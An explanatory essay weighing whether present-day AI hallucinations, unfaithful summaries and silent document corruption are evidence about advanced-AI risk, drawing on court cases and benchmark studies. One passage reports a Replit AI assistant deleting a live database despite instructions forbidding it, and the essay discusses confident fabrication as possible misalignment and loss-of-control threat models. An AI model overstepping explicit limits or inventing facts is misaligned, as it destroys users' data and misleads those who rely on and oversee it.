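# Whether present-day AI errors in facts and summaries are evidence about the risks of advanced AI

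## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently on almost any subject, but they sometimes misstate facts, summarise documents inaccurately and introduce mistakes into files that people ask them to edit. Many researchers worry that much more capable AI systems could cause harm on a very large scale, as do some of the companies building them. People disagree about whether today's errors are evidence about that risk and, if so, whether they suggest it is higher or lower.

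A court case from 2023 shows how the disagreement arises. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had injured his knee. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because the time limit for such claims had run out. Mata's lawyers responded with a filing that cited several earlier decisions that supported his position, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which they attributed to a federal appeals court in 2019. That court never issued such a decision. ChatGPT had generated it when one of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used it for research.

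In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, P. Kevin Castel (2023), examined the text that ChatGPT had supplied. The text names three real judges as the panel, though one of them sits on a different appeals court, and its docket number belongs to another case. It begins with a claim over the death of a George Scaria Varghese, then switches without explanation to an airline's refusal to let an Anish Varghese board in Bangkok. It also cites other decisions that do not exist. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Schwartz had looked for the full decision and failed to find it, but he relied on it anyway, testifying that he "just never thought it could be made up".

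Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 112 cases in May 2025, according to *AI literacy, hallucinations, and the law* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, and 2,184 by October 10, 2026, according to the company blog of Vaquill AI (2026). The database includes only cases that courts caught, and the count rises with the number of lawyers and litigants who use AI as well as with the number of mistakes, so it can't be used as an error rate.

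Michael Borella (2026), writing on the patent-law site Patent Docs, lists made-up legal citations among the real problems that AI causes today. He also argues that false output is "baked into" the design of language models, which is one reason he thinks "the AI apocalypse is almost certainly not coming". Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would kill everyone, discuss the same kind of citation in their online essay *Don’t hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (2025). They answer that the invented precedents are "both a limitation and a misalignment". They argue that the model does something other than what its users want, and that a smarter model with the same fault would be far more dangerous. Both sides explain how the fake citations arise in much the same way.

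Other commentators thought the story was mainly about the lawyers. Managing IP's *Weekly take* called the *Mata* case a lesson in how not to practise law, and said it taught little about a tool then six months old. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* described a wider pattern in which people keep trusting AI's work instead of checking it.

### How a model produces text, and three ways it goes wrong

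A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. Developers train the model by running it on a very large body of writing and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. They then train it further, for instance on people's ratings of its answers.

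The basic procedure does not look anything up. After the words "Varghese v.", the name of an airline is a likely continuation, and after that a volume number, a court and a year. If a real case appears thousands of times in the training text, the most likely continuation is usually true. But some continuation is most likely even when the subject hardly appears there, and the model writes it in the same assured legal style. The model could instead abstain (decline to answer or reply "I don't know"), but training has tended to favour a confident guess. Many products now let a model search the web or read the user's documents. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, notes that this improves accuracy but does not remove the problem. Shao also distinguishes these falsehoods from human ones, which researchers usually trace to bias, motive or an attempt to deceive. A language model can produce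 a false citation without any of these.

Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning a fluent, confident statement by a model that is false or that its source does not support. The definition needs both conditions because either can occur without the other. In one of Shao's examples, Google's AI search summary repeated a false claim from its source, an April Fool's article about microscopic bees that power computers. A summary can also add something true that the source never mentioned.

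*Varghese* is an example of false recall. Factual recall means answering from what the model learned in training, without looking anything up, and here the model had learned nothing accurate to recall. A search of a legal database would have exposed the mistake at once, as it did when Avianca's lawyers and then the court looked for the case.

A summary is faithful if it says only what the source document supports. Scarcella (2026), in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, reported on Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico lawyer who had taken on the appeal of a man serving life for murder. Aarons gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary". The brief he then filed contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist, apparently including a description of the gunman's dark pants and white shirt. The state's supreme court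 fined him $5,000 and held him in contempt. Better recall by the model would not have prevented the error, because the relevant facts were in the materials Aarons had supplied.

Models can also damage data they are editing. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests for this with edits that can be reversed. One test starts with the accounting ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club. The model is told to split the ledger into separate files by type of expense, then to merge those files back into one in date order. Doing both jobs correctly reproduces the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Across many kinds of document and long chains of such edits, the study found "sparse but severe errors" that accumulated silently. Some of this damage is not hallucination, since deleting an entry adds no false statement. It can also be harder to notice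 than a fake court case, because a ledger with one wrong amount looks like any other ledger.

### Capability, reliability and misalignment

Capability is what a system can do at its best under suitable conditions. Reliability is how consistently it does what it is capable of. A system can be high in one and low in the other, so an error alone doesn't settle what the technology can do. Neil Buchanan, half in jest, moves from one to the other in Dorf on Law's *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026). After Google's AI results gave him the wrong score and the wrong winner for a football game, he asks, "If it cannot even collect data competently, can it do anything?" He adds that AI could be dangerous while also being inaccurate and over-hyped.

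In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) define a measure that makes the difference between capability and reliability exact. They study agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks, and run each task several times. If a share *p* of the runs succeeds, the task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. Suppose two imaginary agents each succeed in half of their runs. One succeeds half the time at every task, so *p* is always 0.5 and its consistency is 0. The other always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest, so *p* is always 1 or 0 and its consistency is 1. Both would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark. The inconsistent agent is more capable because it can do every task, but it is much less reliable.

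Rabanser and colleagues count consistency as only one part of reliability. They also ask whether an agent copes with rephrased instructions and broken tools, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how bad its failures are. They treat reliability as separate from capability, so a weaker system can, within its limits, be more dependable than a highly capable one.

Misalignment is a different kind of fault, in which a system's behaviour is directed at something other than what its makers or users intend, however skilled the system is. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, counts harm as misalignment only if the AI system knowingly goes against the developer's intent, and calls it a mistake if the system did not know. The paper uses "know" loosely enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training.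 On this definition, *Varghese* was a mistake if nothing inside ChatGPT registered that the case was fabricated, and something closer to misalignment if anything did. Yudkowsky and Soares do not need this test. They observe that training produced a tendency to write like a confident lawyer where the user wanted a brief fit to file, and they leave open whether anything inside the model deserves to be called a motive. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the fake citation and still disagree about whether to call it misalignment.

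Outward behaviour often doesn't show which kind of failure has occurred. An AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a failure of reliability, but someone else could say the assistant put finishing its task ahead of an explicit order. Only evidence about why the assistant deleted the database could decide between the two descriptions.

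### Routes to harm, and whether as against when

"Advanced AI harm" here means large-scale harm from systems much more capable than most of today's. It could come from misuse, when a person deliberately uses such a system to cause harm. Shah and colleagues give the example of a hacker who uses one to help attack critical infrastructure. It could come from loss of control, when a system acts against its developers' intentions and people cannot stop or correct it. It could also come from an accident. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line by overloading it, because the agent lacks the information that the line needs maintenance.

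The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups these risks differently. It puts reliability problems and loss of control together under "malfunctions", apart from malicious use, and adds systemic risks such as effects on the labour market. This grouping makes sense for a survey of risks, but it hides a difference that matters here. In an accident, the error itself causes the harm, so more errors mean more danger if nothing else changes. In misuse, an attacker who can check the output and try again may tolerate a great many errors. In loss of control, frequent errors would hamper a system that was working against its developers, but they could also be a sign that training does not produce the behaviour developers want.

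How likely AI is to cause serious harm is also a different question from when it might do so. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that hallucinations "could hold AI back for years", but they also say one clever fix could carry AI past a critical threshold. They do not claim to know which will happen, and their case does not depend on it, because they expect someone to build more reliable systems eventually. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) cited hallucination rates in July 2025 among its reasons for thinking that AI with general human ability was remote. It still described alignment as a major unsolved problem that developers would have to face before building such systems. The two sources differ much more on how soon the danger could arrive than on whether it exists. Timing can also affect likelihood, because a delay of twenty years leaves more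 time for safety research than a delay of two, if people use it.

### What makes an error evidence

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of that evidence. It is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio above 1 should raise confidence in the hypothesis, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. If the ratio is exactly 1, confidence should not change, even if the observation is an embarrassing error.

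Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone initially gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that systems able to cause a catastrophe will exist within ten years. Suppose also that errors like today's have a probability of 0.8 if the hypothesis is true and 0.95 if it is false. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the dangerous systems arrive within ten years in 200, and 160 of those show errors like today's. Of the other 800 worlds, 760 show the errors. The hypothesis is therefore true in 160 of the 920 worlds with errors, so seeing the errors lowers the estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 17%.

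If the 0.8 becomes 0.2 and everything else stays the same, the errors appear in only 40 of the first 200 worlds and, as before, in 760 of the others. Those 40 are 5% of the 800 worlds with errors.

| Probability of today's errors if the hypothesis is true | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the hypothesis, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 20% |
| 0.80 | 0.84 | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0.53 | 12% |
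| 0.20 | 0.21 | 5% |

Few people would dispute the 0.95, since nearly everyone would expect error-prone models in a world where dangerous ones are far off. People disagree mostly about the number in the left-hand column, which depends on how surprising it would be to find models inventing court cases less than ten years before systems able to cause a catastrophe. This would be very surprising to someone who thinks that all of a system's abilities rest on one general understanding and rise together. Someone who expects models to be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that people find easy would not be surprised at all.

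The hypothesis in this example is about what systems can do by a certain date, so a fall to 5% may only mean that the danger comes later. Even a capable system does harm only if someone misuses it, loses control of it or has an accident with it. The 2,184 court decisions also do not justify applying the ratio 2,184 times, because once it is known that language models invent citations, another invented citation is expected and adds almost no evidence.

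The same error can also be evidence about a second hypothesis, with its own ratio. A fake court case might make the claim about ten years less probable but make it more probable that developers cannot reliably get models to do what they intend. Someone could therefore consistently agree with Borella that *Varghese* is a sign of weakness and with Yudkowsky and Soares that it is a sign of poor control.

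Four views of the errors recur, and some people hold more than one of them:

- Dangerous AI is far off, because systems that fail at such simple things lack the understanding or the dependability that a catastrophe would require.
- Everyday errors are weak evidence about what comes next, because a model can be bad at recalling facts and still be, or soon become, dangerously good at something else.
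- Made-up answers are an early form of misalignment, because they come from training that has aimed a model's behaviour at something other than what people wanted.
- Unreliable AI is itself the danger, because people and institutions hand it work that it does badly and then do not check the results.

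## How often models get facts and summaries wrong

All four views depend partly on how common these errors are and whether they are becoming rarer. If the errors persist while models improve at everything else, they look more like a sign of a deep limit. Forecasts based on these errors may soon be outdated if error rates are falling quickly. Published error rates range from under 1% to over 80%, mainly because researchers set very different tasks and count different things as failures.

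### Questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on one of the largest studies of AI answers about news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 audience questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. The questions included "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The broadcasters asked more than 3,000 questions in all, including some local ones, but the main percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the shared questions that journalists rated.

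The journalists checked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and editorialising, which means adding a slant that the cited source lacks. They rated each answer on each of these criteria as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Significant sourcing issues were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, followed by inaccuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

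The 45% includes answers whose only significant fault was in their sourcing, so it is not the share of answers that were false. A sourcing fault can be a link to a page that lacks the claim, a missing link, or credit to a broadcaster whose reporting the assistant never used. In each case the claim may be true. Since 31% of answers had a significant sourcing fault, about 14% were counted only for other faults. The 20% is the better guide to false statements because it covers misquotation and what the EBU calls "hallucinated and/or outdated information".

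Gemini accounted for much of the sourcing trouble, with significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, against 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. In more than half of its answers, Gemini used phrases such as "according to Radio France" but linked to someone else's page or to nothing. The EBU suggests that the test's wording may have prompted this, because each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's material where possible. The other three assistants averaged about 34% of answers with a significant issue of any kind and 18% with a significant sourcing issue. All four assistants had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

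Some inaccurate answers were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current Pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same answer. Other answers included invented material. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity included quotations attributed to the union and the city council that do not appear in the sources it cited. Of the 1,053 answers containing direct quotations, 12% had significant faults in those quotations.

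The results also depended heavily on the question. Excluding problems with sourcing, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A different set of 30 questions could have produced a very different overall rate.

The study's one comparison over time is with a smaller BBC test of the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own samples from the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers, but a 14-point drop is still very unlikely to be due to chance. Significant accuracy issues fell only from 31% to 25%, and if the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Most of the clear improvement was in sourcing, context and the separation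 of fact from opinion.

Gemini became more accurate, with its share of faulty answers falling from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. ChatGPT used the same model, GPT-4o, in both rounds, so its result is not evidence about whether newer models are more accurate. The BBC also used paid or business versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which may have hidden some progress.

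Chatbots look considerably better in a test from the summer of 2026. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American public radio network NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. NewsGuard put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude, Grok and Meta AI.

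On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, for instance, pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. When the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, every chatbot rejected the premise. NPR counted an answer as a success only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on one story because it repeated a claim falsely credited to the French magazine *Le Point* and didn't express doubt until the sixth paragraph.

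NPR also checked how often a user would see the false story go unchallenged. This happened less often with chatbots than with the first page of ordinary search results, but more often with the AI summaries that appear above those results. Microsoft Bing's summaries usually failed to debunk the stories, while Google's usually succeeded. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The questions do not represent everyday use, but they are an important test of whether a model will contradict a user who has already accepted a falsehood.

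This test and the EBU study used different standards, so their failure rates of roughly 25% and 45% do not show that chatbots improved between 2025 and 2026. NPR checked the central claim of each answer, not every sentence or link. An answer that correctly blamed Russia for the monastery but cited an irrelevant page would pass NPR's test and could fail the EBU's.

NewsGuard's earlier audits also leave the trend in accuracy unclear. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports NewsGuard's finding that chatbots had begun answering every prompt and had become more prone to spreading falsehoods during breaking news. The EBU adds that chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later. A chatbot that stops declining questions can give more false answers even if it can still answer as many correctly as before. NPR notes that other audits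 by NewsGuard and by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, used similar claims and found a range of failure rates similar to NPR's 2026 result, so that result may not indicate a recovery.

### Recalling facts without looking anything up

Assistants that search the web can fail because they remember something wrongly, find a bad source or misread a good one. A test called AA-Omniscience measures memory alone by giving models no search engine or other tools. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered them so that only an expert would be likely to know the answers (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The models are told to answer only if confident,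 because abstaining is better than being wrong.

One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke made from coal, to one decimal place. A grading model marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and it records a reply such as "I'm not certain" as not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, the three main measures are:

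- Accuracy = *c* / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), the share of all questions that the model gets right.
- Net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*), which takes off a point for each wrong answer and ranges from −100 to 100.
- Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right.

The hallucination rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of those it doesn't get right. It is easy to mistake for the share of all its answers that are wrong. GPT-5 had a rate of 81% at launch, but it got 39% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 81% of the remaining 61%, which is about 49% of the whole test.

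In December 2026 the top model on the current version of the test is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67 at its highest setting. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model answers about 12% of the questions incorrectly. That is about 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. The table compares these results with some from the launch, with the percentages wrong calculated in the same way.

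| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Partly right or no answer | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original, Nov. 2025 | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | 81% |
| Grok 4 | Original, Nov. 2025 | 39% | 39% | 22% | just above 0 | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original, Nov. 2025 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 4.8 | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original, Nov. 2025 | 16% | 22% | 62% | −6 | 26% |
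| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1, Dec. 2026 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 67 | 57% |

In the launch announcement for *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Artificial Analysis stressed that all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus knew slightly less than its rivals but had the best net score because it abstained more often. Fable 5.2 has far fewer gaps in its knowledge and is right about six times as often as it is wrong. When it doesn't know an answer, however, it still tends to give a wrong one, and its hallucination rate is higher than the 48% of Claude 4.1 Opus.

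Google's Gemini 4 Carbon almost always abstains or gives a partly correct answer where Fable 5.2 would often guess. At its medium setting it has a hallucination rate of 4%, the lowest on the current test, so it gets at most 4% of all the questions wrong. It also gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.2. It isn't in the top three on net score, where third place is 64, so its accuracy can't be above about two-thirds. A lawyer looking for precedents might still prefer Gemini 4 Carbon because it makes fewer things up, but Fable 5.2 might suit someone who wants more correct answers and can easily check them.

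A small model called LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. A low rate therefore doesn't prove that a model knows a lot, and a model could reach 0% by declining every question. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would also have a net score of 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

The gap between 57% and 4% is the most important result for the argument about advanced AI. It suggests that how often models make up answers depends a good deal on how companies train and tune them, including whether the training rewards a guess more than an admission of ignorance. If made-up answers were an unavoidable product of language modelling at the present level of ability, two leading models should not differ so much. The test is a limited guide to ordinary use, because its questions are deliberately obscure and most people who need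 a fact like the heating value of coke would let the model look it up.

### Summarising documents that the model can see

Since 2023, Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, has measured how faithfully models summarize text. It gives each model a set of passages and asks it to summarize each one using only the information in that passage. A detection program then scores each summary from 0 to 1 for consistency with the passage. Vectara's hallucination rate is the share of completed summaries that score below 0.5. AA-Omniscience uses the same name for a different measure.

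Vectara's leaderboard originally used about 1,000 passages, but by 2025 the best models made almost no errors on them, so it could no longer show which was better. In late 2025 Vectara switched to more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. About half are complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models, had the lowest error rate, at 3.3%, while the much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%.

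These are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Their high rates don't fit the expectation that all of a system's abilities improve together. The rates may be high because these models draw inferences, which help with mathematical problems but break Vectara's instruction not to infer anything. Reasoning does not always lead to unfaithful summaries, however. Vectara reported a rate of only 0.8% for OpenAI's o3-mini-high, another reasoning model, on the older, easier passages.

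The length of a summary also affects the score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every sentence has an independent 1% chance of containing an unsupported claim. A four-sentence summary then has about a 4% chance of containing at least one, and a twelve-sentence summary about 11%. A model could therefore seem to get worse simply because longer documents led to longer summaries.

The detector also makes mistakes, so a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point between two models on the original leaderboard deserves little weight. Vectara's paper *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* introduces a different scoring method because of limitations in existing detectors. This method gives a language model examples of hallucinations that people have labelled, then asks it to judge new cases.

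Summaries can also mislead more subtly, by stating a conclusion more broadly than the source does. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, looked for this in 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of abstracts and articles from leading scientific and medical journals. They checked for three changes: a finding about certain patients becoming a statement about patients in general, a result in the past tense moving into the present, and a description becoming a recommendation.

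Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion of this kind. When the researchers asked ChatGPT-4o for summaries, 65 of the 100 contained one, and when they also told it to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. With the same instruction, DeepSeek's number rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24. Across the different prompts, summaries by ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and LLaMA 3.3 70B contained broad conclusions more often than the originals did, by 26 to 73 percentage points.

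Peters and Chin-Yee counted any broadening of a claim as a departure from the source, even if other evidence supported the broader claim. For example, they counted changing "the drug reduced symptoms" to "the drug reduces symptoms". Many readers would not call that a hallucination, although in medicine it can matter a great deal whether a result applies to the people in one trial or to everyone with the disease. Their measure is therefore broader than Vectara's, and the 73% figure is not the share of summaries that invent facts.

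Newer models tended to do worse in this study, but not always. ChatGPT-4.5 produced an excess of 21 points on the medical abstracts, less than half of ChatGPT-4o's 45 with the same simple prompt. When the setting that controls randomness was zero, the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower than at a commonly used higher setting. The researchers tested the newer models in March 2025, several generations before today's leading systems, so the results cannot show whether the problem has kept growing.

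### How often people get their sources wrong

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared language models' summaries of medical articles with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The expert summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 20% of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, that ratio would imply about 55% for the models' summaries. The human summaries were by specialists doing a familiar job, so the comparison shows that those models fell short of good human work, but not how they compared with a typical student or busy journalist.

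Researchers are less careful when they cite one another. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that checked about 32,000 "quotations", meaning claims that a medical text attributes to a source, verbatim or not. They estimated that 16.9% were wrong in some way and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one minor error, a text referred to 42 patients where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. In a major one, a text made a strong claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the condition.

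The individual studies varied widely, so the averages are rough. Baethge and Jergas found no sign that accuracy had improved since research on the subject began in the 1980s. Medicine made great progress over those decades even though misquotation continued, so these errors are poor evidence that medical researchers understand nothing or can achieve little.

Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found, according to NPR, that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Only a small fraction of these claims were fabrications, and the rest lacked citations. One in nine is about 11%, which is between the human rates for serious errors and for all errors. The tasks differ too much to rank people against machines using these rates, but the rates are not evidence of an enormous gap.

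The EBU's 45% must be interpreted more carefully because it counts whole answers rather than single claims. If an author makes ten claims about sources, each with an independent 8% chance of being seriously wrong, there is about a 57% chance that the text contains at least one serious error. The EBU did not ask its journalists to rate human answers to the same questions, so its study has no human rate to compare with the assistants'.

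The kinds of error also differ. Baethge and Jergas studied claims that misrepresent a source. Assistants in the EBU study sometimes produced links to pages that had never existed, which is closer to what happened in *Mata*. A reader who knows how often people misquote papers may still not expect a citation to a source that doesn't exist.

### Which errors are falling

The clearest improvement is in recall. An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results shows that the best net score on the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions rose from 4.8 at launch to 33 by the time Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the table. Because the questions were the same, this rise is better evidence of progress than the later jump to 67.

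That later score comes from version 1.1 of the test, which appeared in October 2026. The company cut the number of questions to 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it removed "saturated" questions, which no longer separated the models, and the 600 it had already published. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and warned against comparing scores directly with the original version. Most models score lower on the new version, so the comparison with launch probably understates how much recall has improved.

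Such a change can hide progress. For example, a model that gets 80 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 10 has an accuracy of 80% and a net score of 70. If the testers remove 60 of the questions it gets right, leaving 20 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined, its accuracy falls to 50% and its net score to 25, although the model has not changed. Its hallucination rate stays at 50%, because that measure ignores correct answers. Removing easy questions therefore can't by itself explain why Fable 5.2 guesses so often when it lacks an answer, though the new questions may have had some effect.

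Models have become more faithful when summarizing easy documents. In Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023), GPT-4 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.0%. By August 2025 several models were below 1%, although Vectara had also changed its detector, which may account for part of the drop. At the end of 2025 Vectara switched to harder documents, and the best rate rose to 3.3%. Because only the test had changed, plotting both sets of figures on one graph would wrongly suggest that models had become several times less faithful.

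A trend is harder to find on the new documents. Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a blog post that reproduces Vectara's results from March 2026, lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 10.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved on Gemini 3 Pro's 13.6%, but one pair of models over a few months is weak evidence of a trend. For overgeneralised science summaries, the only comparison across generations suggests that newer models do worse, and it ends in early 2025. For news, the BBC's comparison ends in summer 2025 and leaves open whether factual accuracy improved. None of these tests covers long editing jobs.

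Tests of other abilities have the same problem with replacement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field, notes that models now master within months tests that were meant to stay difficult for years. If developers replace the solved questions with harder ones, models still get some wrong however much they have improved. Keeping the old questions lets scores approach perfection, and they then show little about how models handle the difficult documents on which people may most want help. Judging the trend fairly requires the same questions and the same scoring at two dates. So far, such comparisons have shown improvement much more convincingly in recall than in summarising long, difficult texts.

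## How models damage data and documents they work on

When a model edits a file, the user may never read most of the result, whereas they would read a chatbot's answer to a question. A mistake can therefore stay in the file until somebody relies on it, and the next edit starts from the damaged version. This makes error rates for single answers a poor guide to what happens over weeks of work on the same file.

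The most detailed evidence comes from DELEGATE-52, the test of reversible edits that Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in April 2026. It consists of 310 "work environments" from 52 kinds of professional work, including accounting, crystallography, genealogy and music notation. Each environment contains a real document of about 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten possible edits, and related files that the edits don't require.

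### One ledger, twenty edits

In the Hack Club example, the model receives the ledger along with the organisation's chart of accounts, its expense policy and three documents irrelevant to the job. One session splits the ledger, and a new session of the same model, with no record of the first, merges the resulting files. If the first session leaves out a payment, the second can't restore it because it never receives the original ledger. The payment will then be missing when the researchers' program compares the merged ledger with the original.

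This makes one round trip, or two interactions. The merged ledger, including any damage, then goes into another round trip, and a full run has ten. Other edits convert the amounts to euros, divide the entries by who received a reimbursement, or rewrite the ledger in a different bookkeeping format.

For each of the 52 fields, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts, compares those rather than the exact wording, and scores the final version from 0 to 100. In a recipe, the ingredients count for 40% of the score, the steps for 40% and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score a lot, while writing 200 g as 0.2 kg doesn't affect it.

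A high score shows that the content survived, but not necessarily that the model did the edits well. A model that returned the ledger unchanged both times would score 100. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 individual steps. The models attempted at least part of the instruction in about 94% of them, but only part of it in roughly one step in six. A half-finished edit is easier to undo, so the scores may be slightly too high.

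### How much of the documents survived

The three best models lost an average of 25% of the content over 20 interactions. The average across all 19 models was 50%. The last column of the table gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the document's score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
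| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were nearly 16 points apart after ten, so a short trial would not have shown which was safer for a long job.

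Severe failures account for more than 80% of the damage in every model, so documents did not decay slowly and evenly as the averages suggest. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, 62% of runs had no severe failure. Severe failures lowered its average score across all runs by 19 points, or about 50 points for each document that had one. Someone whose first few documents came back intact would have had little warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro could evidently do most of these edits, so much of its trouble looks more like unreliability than a lack of capability. Some of it may still be a lack of capability, because a model could fail at the same edits every time.

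The stronger models also do damage that is harder to see. For GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, the two weakest, over 70% of the loss was missing content. For the two Claude 4.6 models, about a quarter was missing content, and the rest was content that was present but wrong. A bookkeeper might notice that a ledger has shrunk by half, but would have to check the entries to find a changed amount.

Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python files without loss. Laban and colleagues call a model "ready" for a field if it scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields, more than any other model. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on prose. They had particular trouble with edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting and merging the ledger.

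Laban and colleagues connect this pattern to earlier findings that models do best where a computer can check the answer, which makes automatic training easier. They suggest using their own scoring programs for training, since these could provide such checks in the other fields. If that worked, it would show that the poor scores outside programming largely result from what developers have trained models to do. The Python result already makes it hard to argue that language models cannot preserve a document through repeated edits.

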